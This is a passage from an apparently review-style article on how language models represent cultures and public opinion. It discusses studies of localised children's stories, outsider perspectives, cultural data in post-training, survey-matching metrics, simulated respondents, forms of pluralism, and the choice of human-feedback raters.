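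An even spread could also explain some of the apparent exoticism. It gives each aspect about 9 per cent, far more than residents gave to fashion (1.5 per cent) or religious rituals (3.4 per cent). But it is also far more than they gave to sports (0.5 per cent), which include football and other activities that are not exotic.

Even the trend with distance from the United States is uncertain, partly because it is based on only nine countries. One of the study's measures of fit is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. A description that gave every answer equal weight would score about 0.7 for Brazil and 0.5 for Japan, only because Brazilians' answers were more varied. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how concentrated each country's answers were.

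All three models are now out of date. Newer ones might do better, but *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which compared successive models in several languages, found that US-centred bias did not consistently rise or fall as models became more capable.

### Templated and holistic stories

Counting topics reveals little about how a model treats them. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, looked at this more closely by asking what changes when a model writes the same kind of story for children of different nationalities. They distinguish two ways to adapt a story:

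- **Templated localisation** keeps the plot and swaps the details. Mark stops for coffee in Chicago after baseball practice, Biren stops for tea in Bangalore after cricket practice, and each goes back to return some extra change.
- **Holistic localisation** changes the story itself. Mark returns a five-dollar bill to a bagel shop in Pittsburgh, while Biren, a tired driver in Mumbai, turns round in heavy traffic to return a passenger's bag.

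People often want templated localisation, for instance when a teacher adapts a maths problem. But it can misrepresent life in a country even if every detail is correct, because the events and values may be those of another place.

Bhatt and colleagues had five models write stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for 193 nationalities. With five stories per combination, each model produced 120,625. They then scored how closely each word *w* was tied to each nationality *c*:

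score = ln[*p*(*w*, *c*) ÷ (*p*(*w*) × *p*(*c*))] ÷ −ln *p*(*w*, *c*)

The score is 0 when a word and a nationality occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they only occur together. A separate program learned to guess the nationality from the story and was nearly always right, scoring 0.968 out of 1 on stories by GPT-4o mini. Bhatt and colleagues then hid the words with the highest scores, a few at a time. Once they hid 11 per cent of the vocabulary, the program did no better than chance. For stories by the other models, the figure was between 9 and 17 per cent.

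Many of the remaining phrases recurred across nationalities. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a hidden name, appeared in stories for all 193. In stories for 58 nationalities, a child loved to play a sport whose name was hidden, which was baseball for Americans and cricket for Indians.

This is good evidence that most of the obvious differences are in names, places and objects, but weaker evidence that nothing else differs. The program learned from complete stories, where a name like Arjun can be enough to identify the nationality, so it could succeed without learning subtler clues in the plot. Retraining it on the stories with those words hidden would have been a harder test. Some national differences remained after the words were removed. Two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for the same nationality shared 2.5 per cent of their four-word sequences on average, and two for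 different nationalities shared 2.1 per cent.

Both of those figures are low, so the models were not literally filling in blanks. The study did not include stories by human authors, who also reuse plots. The models were fairly old, and the stories were all in English and for children.

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and, partly by reading them, came to a similar conclusion about plots. In most of the stories they describe, someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their heritage, and puts things right by organising a community event. In a Ghanaian version, the young people are absorbed in their phones until the main character holds a festival of traditional dance. In Norwegian versions, the heroine meets forest spirits before organising the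 event. Exceptions include Indian stories in which the main character wants to leave the village for an education, though many of these characters come back.

The details that distinguish countries can also be stereotypes. Bhatt and colleagues compared their lists of national words with a collection of stereotypes that residents of each country had rated. Stereotypes were a tiny part of the lists; for GPT-4o mini, the highest share was 1.9 per cent, for Australia. In 42 of the 61 countries where the lists contained any, raters considered them neutral or harmless on average. In the other 19, mostly in the Global South, raters considered them offensive on average.

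Adding more national detail does not necessarily make an output more faithful. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, give the example of an image generator that adds a mosque to a picture of two people shaking hands in Iran. They trained a generator further on pictures for one country and recorded the change in its parameters, τ. They could then add any fraction α of that change to the original model:

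adapted model = original model + α × τ

Changing α altered the balance between cultural accuracy, exaggeration and invented details. The main comparisons used 0.7 of the full change. A handshake in Tehran usually looks like a handshake anywhere else, and a faithful picture has to reflect that.

### The outsider's view

Rettberg and Wigers think GPT-4o mini describes most countries from an outsider's point of view. They suggest that a model trained mainly on American text will associate Norway's fjords with cruises and the film *Frozen*, while one trained on a local newspaper might associate them with ferries, bridges and fishing. This failure is different from a stereotype. Fjord cruises are popular, so the description is accurate, but it gives a visitor's view of the country.

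Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, asked five models to write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in one of ten countries, and had another model judge whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. The reporter sounded like an insider in more than 88 per cent of American scripts on average, but like an outsider in 73 to 94 per cent of Papua New Guinean scripts, depending on the model. Reporters asked Americans about their own thinking, while they asked Chinese and Pakistani interviewees mostly about tradition. The rarity of outsiders in the American scripts would still need explaining even if an outsider is a reasonable choice for an English-language interview in Papua New Guinea.

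One explanation is that text that names a group is often written about its members rather than by them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, make this argument about groups within the United States. They asked 3,200 Americans to answer questions either as themselves or as they imagined members of another group would, and compared the answers with those of four models from 2023. For several groups, including people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. For example, GPT-4, when asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

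The argument probably applies to countries too. Norwegians writing a ferry timetable have no reason to mention that the ferry is Norwegian, but travel guide writers mention it often. A model trained on a lot of text by Norwegians may therefore still draw on travel guides when a prompt contains the word "Norway".

If so, more data will help with some failures but not others. It should help when a model lacks information about a culture. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced the outputs of OLMo-7B back to its pretraining data, which is public. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures, then searched the data for documents that linked each dish or garment to each culture. They counted a link as memorised if it stood out clearly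 from the links to other cultures.

By this test, 46 per cent of the foods and 26 per cent of the clothes were memorised. Cultures that appeared often in the data had more memorised items, and some rare ones had none. For these, the model gave items common everywhere, such as chicken and jeans, or items from better-known cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans. The evidence is correlational and comes from a single small model, but it supports the usual argument for broad coverage in training data.

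More information did not change the reporter's position, however. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o relevant passages about each country from Wikipedia or Reddit, and the bias did not improve. Instructions about fairness did reduce the gap between countries, as did having the model criticise and rewrite its own scripts:

| GPT-4o scripts with an outsider's view | United States | India | Papua New Guinea | Gap between US and average of other nine |
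|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 0.0% | 40.9% | 80.9% | 56.3 points |
| Fairness instructions | 48.8% | 93.2% | 100.0% | 36.9 points |
| Repeated criticism and rewriting | 80.4% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 12.5 points |

The gap shrank because the American scripts moved towards an outsider's view, while the others moved further from an insider's. This is fairer in that the model treats countries more alike, but a Papua New Guinean is now less likely to recognise its interviews as local.

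### The culture funnel

Cultural material might be scarcer in post-training data than in pretraining data. For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, mostly from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from public datasets. An item counted as cultural if it involved things like customs, values, social biases, food or holidays.

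| Stage of training | Dataset | Cultural items | Within humanities and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% | 88.3% |
| Examples of good answers | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% | 49.0% |
| Preferences between answers | UltraFeedback | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| Worked reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26.0% |

The overall share rises from 12 to 18 per cent between the second stage and the third, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline. Subject matter explains some of the pattern. Mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the tagged items in Dolci Instruct and 89 per cent in OpenThoughts, and mathematical text seldom mentions cultural details such as holidays. Within humanities and arts the decline is steady, though the last figure is based on only 73 items.

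The drop after pretraining is too large to dismiss, but its exact size means little. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. Their pretraining sample also included 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 in each other language, so only about an eighth of it was English. The four datasets come from different makers, so they are not successive stages in the training of any one model.

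People also find it hard to agree on what counts as cultural. Three human taggers labelled a subset of the items in each of several languages. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on which places the items were about.

It is unclear how much cultural material the later stages should have. In a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, 24 per cent of items were cultural, about twice the share in Dolci Instruct. Later-stage data can contain far more if its makers look for it. The Aya dataset, written by volunteers in many countries, was 68 per cent cultural, and PRISM, a set of conversations with people from around the world, was 50 per cent.

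The experiments in *The Culture Funnel*, subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", show that having cultural data is not enough. Sahu and colleagues took a small multilingual model that was already post-trained and trained it further on only the cultural items from a translated version of Dolci Instruct. Its score rose by 0.2 of a point on a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 in mathematics.

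In a second experiment, they trained an earlier version of the model on the whole dataset, with and without labels for culture, place, subject, task and language. With the labels, the social-norms score rose by 8 points and the social-bias score by 6, though the cultural-knowledge score fell by 1. Both versions learned from the same examples, but the labels made some of that knowledge easier to use. This would also help a model that has read the ferry timetable but does not connect it with Norway.

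### Whether a country has one authentic profile

These comparisons with residents all assume that a country has a profile to match. The Google survey's account of its sample shows how hard it is to establish one. Van Liemt and colleagues call the sample nationally representative, but they aimed for equal numbers of men and women and of people in each of five age groups. Those targets were meant to cover each group, and the sample did not always meet them. According to their table, two thirds of the Indonesian respondents were aged 35 to 44 and none were older. Indians had to answer in English, which most Indians do not speak. The survey's own analysis weighted the answers to correct for such imbalances, but the weights for India in the nine-country study match simple counts of respondents.

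The profile also changes with the question. When asked to choose the three social identities most important to their culture from a list of 19, 68 per cent of Indonesians included religion or tradition. But in the weights from the open question, religious rituals account for only 3.5 per cent of Indonesian labels. Part of the difference comes from the labelling. Borobudur, a Buddhist temple named by an Indonesian, and the Ram temple in Ayodhya, named by an Indian, were both labelled as architecture, which does not show whether the respondents were thinking of faith, history or the building itself. The word "artefacts" in the question may also have led people to name monuments.

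Customs, like opinions, differ within countries. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday life, and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, but the answer was the same in every region for only 52 of them (39.4 per cent). The usual gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south and clothes in the east and west.

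Five people recruited online are a very small sample for a region of hundreds of millions of people. The matching was also strict, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about festive clothes. Even so, some differences are substantial. For example, the traditional game at harvest festivals is bull-taming (*jallikattu*) in the south and kite-flying in central India.

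Madhusudan and colleagues asked eight models about India without naming a region. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than those in the Google study. They chose central and northern answers more often than expected by chance, and eastern and western ones less often. The researchers suggest that the cause is the dominance of Hindi, the main language of the north and centre, in Indian web text and films. A model could move away from an American view of India and still present one part of the country as the whole, as the Lynds did with Muncie. Dividing India into regions leaves the same problem on a smaller scale, because the five respondents in the east failed to agree on nearly half of the questions.

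A set of national weights can still be useful as a summary of what people answered, but descriptions should not be built from it. In Japan 56 per cent of the labels were for architecture, yet few people there would want a chatbot to devote 56 per cent of an introduction to Japan to buildings. Residents who name what matters most to them also leave out what everyone around them already knows, such as how to behave on a train, which a newcomer to Osaka needs to learn. A more direct check would be to show residents the finished descriptions and ask whether they recognise their own lives in them, which the nine-country study did not do.

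## Opinion surveys: which public a language model resembles

Opinion polls allow a more exact comparison than descriptions of a culture do, because pollsters ask everyone the same question with the same possible answers. Researchers can ask a model that question too and compare its answers with the public's. Authenticity still means fidelity, in this case to how opinion divides within a particular population.

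### How the comparison works

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that later studies followed. They used OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls. They give the model a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer", and record the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. They leave out any option to refuse, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compare them with the shares of respondents who chose each answer.

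Their measure is the Wasserstein distance *W*, the least movement that turns one set of shares into the other. Moving the whole population by one step along the scale of answers counts as 1. With *N* possible answers, the score for a question is:

score = 1 − *W* ÷ (*N* − 1)

A perfect match scores 1. In this invented example, the public is divided over how much something worries them:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Score |
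|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model with even answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Model with one answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |

The model that spreads its answers evenly across the options has learned nothing about the public, yet it scores higher than a model that always gives a common answer. A model can therefore get a fairly high score just by spreading its answers evenly.

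### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. Every group was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

Models trained on human feedback were generally less representative than models with pretraining alone. The scores of two OpenAI models show the pattern:

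| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.069 |

The tuned model's answers became less like those of every group, but the change was smallest for liberals and the well-off. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99 per cent. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was over 99 per cent, far higher than among actual liberals. Every model matched some groups poorly, including widowed people and those aged 65 or over. OpenAI's account of an earlier project listed almost nobody over 65 among the workers who supplied feedback. AI21's tuned model matched public opinion about as well as its pretrained models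 did, so human feedback does not always make a model less representative.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. They scored how similar one Anthropic model's answers were to each country's as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the shares given to each answer. This distance is 0 when the shares are identical, and it ignores the order of the answers. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

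When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. In comparison, 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

Naming a country in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to that country's, but sometimes by stereotyping its people. On sex between unmarried adults, about 31 per cent of Russians answered "morally unacceptable" and 42.1 per cent "morally acceptable". When the prompt asked how a Russian would respond, the model gave those answers probabilities of 73.9 and 0.5 per cent.

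Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This does not necessarily contradict OpinionQA, because a model can move further from every country while the nearest one stays the same. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after tuning and found this kind of movement. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The two countries' answers were 0.26 apart, so even the untuned model was further from each country than they were from each other.

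### Answers that change with the question format

A survey of a model means little if trivial changes to the questionnaire alter the result. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that they favoured answers in particular positions or with particular labels, such as "A". Once the researchers randomised the order of the answers, models of every size chose the options at more nearly equal rates. The models then seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread.

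Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the answer options, and their findings held, so option order does not explain them. But their score favors answers spread evenly across the options, which may account for some of the pretrained models' advantage. This bias cannot account for text-davinci-003's resemblance to liberals, because that model's answers were very uneven.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model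 appears to resemble.

Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked it to compare 11 countries in pairs. It ranked the countries when given a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when given a five-point scale that had one. The neutral answer may only be a safe one, so neither scale is clearly the better measure of the model's real values, and a report based on either alone would mislead.

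People also respond to the order and wording of survey options, and pollsters have ways to allow for this. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the options moved models' average answers by about a fifth of the scale. It uses one of the pollsters' methods, presenting the options in each order for half of the samples. Averaging over both orders removes much of the effect of order, but it doesn't settle whether to offer a neutral option, or whether a model that picks a letter in a survey would express the same view in a conversation.

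### Newer models and the loss of spread

Newer models can match average opinion quite well. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 had the highest average match with the World Values Survey, at 0.86 out of 1, although no model matched every country. But a model can match the average without reflecting how much people disagree, and most later evidence suggests that post-training removes disagreement.

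In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B at successive stages of its training. Each test gave the model a short description of a real respondent from one of 12 countries and asked it to predict that person's answer to a question. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the answers. The ratio was 1.22 for the pretrained model and fell to 0.59 after training on examples of good answers, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. Later stages of training restored little of the lost variation.

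Ziaei then trained the model further on survey answers. Accuracy rose to 57.9 per cent, the best in the study, but the spread fell to 0.50. The spread was 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the rich Western countries. The two results are connected, because always giving each question's most common answer is right 52.6 per cent of the time and has no spread. A developer who rewards correct guesses about individuals also rewards the model for leaving out minorities. Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities hardly helped, so the fault was in the probabilities themselves.

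The pattern extends beyond opinions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predicted nearly 26 million responses by participants in psychology experiments. Pretrained models almost always predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did. In the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small.

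*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports an exception, in which post-training brought one open model's answers closer to those in the World Values Survey but further from those in OpinionQA and one other survey. The effect of post-training probably depends on what the training examples contain and, where people judge the answers, on who those people are.

Loss of spread is also one of two objections that Wang and colleagues raise to using models in place of human participants. The other is their finding that models often describe a group as outsiders do. Wang's team collected 100 answers per question from each of 16 groups and from models told to speak as members of those groups. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five answer categories. When asked about life as a non-binary person,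 models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant talked about using both "he" and "they". Raising the randomness setting made the models' answers nonsensical before they became as varied as the human ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to pretraining, which they say rewards the likeliest text. But a model does best at pretraining when its probabilities match the frequencies in its data, as in the breakfast example, and all four of their models had also been trained further after pretraining. Ziaei's step-by-step results suggest that later training is responsible.

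Wang and colleagues' explanation that models answer like outsiders because they draw on text written about a group, not by its members, has better support. When they replaced a label such as "Black woman" with a name common in the group, the models' answers often moved closer to those of Black participants. The problem did not appear in every task. When judging whether a message was offensive, the models were no closer to outsiders than to members.

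### Three ways to reflect disagreement

None of this says what a model ought to do with a divided public. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three targets, which they call forms of pluralism:

- **Covering the reasonable views** (Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable ideas). The response includes every answer that has some evidence behind it or the support of a significant part of the population.
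- **Adopting a requested view** (steerable pluralism). The model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a moral theory or a country's culture.
- **Matching a population's shares** (distributional pluralism). The model gives each answer as often as the people in a reference population do.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the last target as:

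*P*<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer and *g* is the reference group of people. *P*<sub>M</sub> is the probability that the model answers *y*, and *P*<sub>H</sub> is the share of people in *g* who do.

Suppose a city asks residents whether to expand its car-free streets, and 50% want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model could explain all three views in one response. If asked to speak for people with limited mobility, it could base its argument on their needs. It could also match the residents' shares across many responses, recommending broad expansion in 50% of them, expansion with exemptions in 30% and no change in 20%.

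Each target requires a decision that cannot be derived from the data alone. Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and a careless choice gives a fringe position the same standing as the others. Someone must also decide which perspectives users may request, and a broad label such as a nationality invites stereotypes. Matching the shares of opinion in a population requires choosing that population, which for a global model includes deciding whether countries or persons count equally. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA mostly measure how well a model meets this last target, though Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe, not a benchmark for developers to maximise.

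### A perfect total with every group wrong

A model can match a population exactly and still be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers:

| Share choosing option A | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The total is the average of the groups, weighted by size. For the people it is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, and for the model ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the answers. For the first group it is ½ × (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6, so 60 per cent of the group would have to change their answers to match the model's distribution.

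If the groups were young and old people, a campaigner relying on the model would canvass the wrong age group, even though the model's overall score was perfect. Checking groups separately prevents this only for the groups checked. The same reversal could still occur between men and women within each age group, and finer divisions leave fewer respondents in each group for estimating the true shares.

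The example is hypothetical, but Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found many real reversals. They had GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, answer eight policy questions as 640 fictional Koreans, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age, education and region. They then took 110 pairs of groups that differed in a national survey and checked whether the same group was more favourable in the model's answers. The order matched the survey in 49 pairs and was reversed in 51, and the other ten were ties. Some of the survey differences were too small to mean much, but of the 39 pairs that differed by more than five percentage points, 14 matched and 19 were reversed.

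The totals were also wrong, by an average of 31 points. Choosing at random between the two answers would have been off by only nine points, because Koreans were fairly evenly divided on most of the questions. The model's answers were nearly unanimous on several. On a question about work and family, all of its fictional citizens took the same side, while only 61 per cent of real respondents took that side. Adding a life story to the demographic details did not help, and the five other models had similar problems.

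### What simulated respondents can do

Other researchers report much better results from simulated respondents. Part of the conflict arises because two different tasks share one name. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between asking a model many times to answer as one member of the public and asking it directly what share of the public would give each answer. They tested both on 59 Pew questions about economics, for Americans in general and for six groups. The figures are average total variation distances, so lower is better.

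| | Answering as individuals | Estimating the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, pretrained | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretrained | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training made these models worse at playing respondents but better at estimating what respondents would say. A post-trained model can therefore contain decent information about public opinion that does not show in its own answers. When playing different groups, the post-trained models exaggerated the differences between them by a factor of about two, while the pretrained models made the groups too similar. On this measure, the pretrained models playing respondents barely improved on a baseline that gives every answer an equal share, but they did clearly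 better on a measure that takes the order of the answers into account.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reached a similar result with GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions and 20 groups. Asking the model once for the share of a group choosing each answer was more accurate than simulating 20 individuals in 77 per cent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. Estimation can also work across countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested models' estimates of how far people in 125 countries underestimate their neighbours' willingness to pay for climate action. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with survey results, but GPT's and Gemini's were off by 13 to 15 points on average. The models' training data may have included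 summaries of published surveys, so some of these successes could be recall.

More detailed information about individuals also helps. Ziaei describes work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed people for two hours and gave the transcripts to a model. The model reproduced their survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later. For instance, if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the model would get 68 per cent right. This answers much of the objection about flattening, but it requires a long interview with each person, which removes most of the saving.

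Newer methods change the training. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a pretrained model on more than 40 sources that contain many valid answers to the same kind of question, including survey responses. The model is given a description of the task, followed by real answers in random order, and learns to predict each one. Because the order is random, the model predicts best when its probabilities match the distribution of answers. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the resulting model predicted the answers better than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons and equally well in the other.

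Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model directly on the share of respondents who chose each answer in OpinionQA. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Making all the answers less extreme was enough to lower it to 0.17, so much of the gain came from lower confidence rather than knowledge of the public. Learning also carried over unevenly between topics, and a version trained on answers from a quiz show lost its ability to write creatively. Ziaei's attempt to use a reward based on the distribution of answers failed, and the spread collapsed to 0.21.

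Together, these results reasonably support using simulated samples in pilot studies, where a researcher can check them against real answers. Simulated samples are a poor substitute for surveying the public, particularly for small or little-documented groups. Even a perfect simulated sample would not be authentic self-expression, because it would contain nobody's own opinion.

### Why matching a poll is different from answering a person

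A poll reports the range of answers people give, but a chatbot usually gives each user only one. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer plan A and 40 per cent prefer plan B, the choice is a matter of taste, and the model knows nothing about the user. If it recommends A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time, a user has a 52 per cent chance of getting the plan they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always recommends A, the chance is 60 per cent, but people who prefer B never get their plan. If it first asks about the user's preferences, it could suit nearly everyone.

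Proportional answers are even worse for factual questions. If 30 per cent of a population hold a false belief about a medicine, a model that matches the population will repeat that belief to 30 per cent of those who ask. Sorensen and colleagues accept that proportional answers are inappropriate in settings such as customer support, where a company needs predictable answers.

Wu and Bodhwani therefore distinguish personalisation from representing a population, and point out that success at one does not imply success at the other. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats personalisation as a case of adopting a requested view, where the user's own values serve as the request. Either way, a system that suits each user can leave all of them unaware of what others think. On a contested public question, an account of the main positions and the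 reasons for them would probably serve most users better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can train even a small model to give such answers.

The shares still matter to a researcher who draws a thousand answers, and to a user who asks what Americans think about gun control, though the user needs an accurate statement of the percentages rather than one opinion drawn at random from them. A chatbot that gives millions of people the same side of an argument could also shift public opinion, even if each answer seems reasonable. Matching its answers to the poll's shares would reduce that pressure across all users, but each user would still hear only one side.

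## Human feedback: how the choice of participants changes a model

Models lose much of their range of opinions in post-training, which is also when developers can choose the people a model learns from. Web text comes from whoever happened to publish it, but developers decide how many raters to hire, where to find them and what to ask them. If a model resembles too few people, an obvious remedy is to collect feedback from more kinds of people.

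### From many preferences to one score

In the usual method, raters compare several answers to the same request. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a single score for any answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024).

A common formula for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, where *r* is an answer's score:

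probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

If 70 out of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 30 prefer a gentle one, the formula fits best when the blunt answer's score is about 0.85 higher, since ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85. The size of the minority can still be calculated from that difference, but the next step can almost eliminate the gentle answer. Training pushes the chatbot towards high scores while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(*r* ÷ β), where *r* is the answer's score and a smaller β means a looser limit, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If both answers start out equally likely, the chatbot gives the blunt answer 70 per cent of the time when β is 1, and about 4,800 times for every gentle one when β is 0.1.

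Comparisons also ignore how strongly people feel. If the 70 raters score A at 60 out of 100 and B at 55, while the other 30 score A at 10 and B at 80, A wins the vote 70 to 30. But B has the higher average score, 62.5 compared with 45. So whether the minority loses depends partly on what the developers ask and how they combine the replies.

Such disagreements can correlate with annotators' demographic groups. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) describes work at Google in which annotators who identified as Black agreed with the majority's label significantly less often than others did. In another dataset, South Asian women were 53 per cent less likely than white men to rate a conversation as safe. If a developer publishes only the majority's label, later users of the data cannot see these differences, so Davani and Prabhakaran recommend keeping each person's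 judgement.

### PRISM: who chooses and who is satisfied

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person completed a survey about their background and values, then talked to chatbots about topics they chose. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

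PRISM combines two kinds of representativeness. In the United Kingdom and the United States, the team tried to match census proportions for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, it ran 33 country studies, with quotas meant to give each world region a similar number of participants. Everyone had to speak English, and the full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were divided on how important it was for a model to match their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The choice of participants is therefore likely to matter more for questions about values, such as abortion, than for questions of fact, such as the capital of France.

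The models ranked differently with different groups of raters. Of the 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower with American participants than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower with participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher with those from Africa. But when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the leading models also varied a great deal, so chance may account for some of the regional differences. Rankings also varied by topic. One model did well in controversial conversations and poorly in ordinary ones, while another did the opposite.

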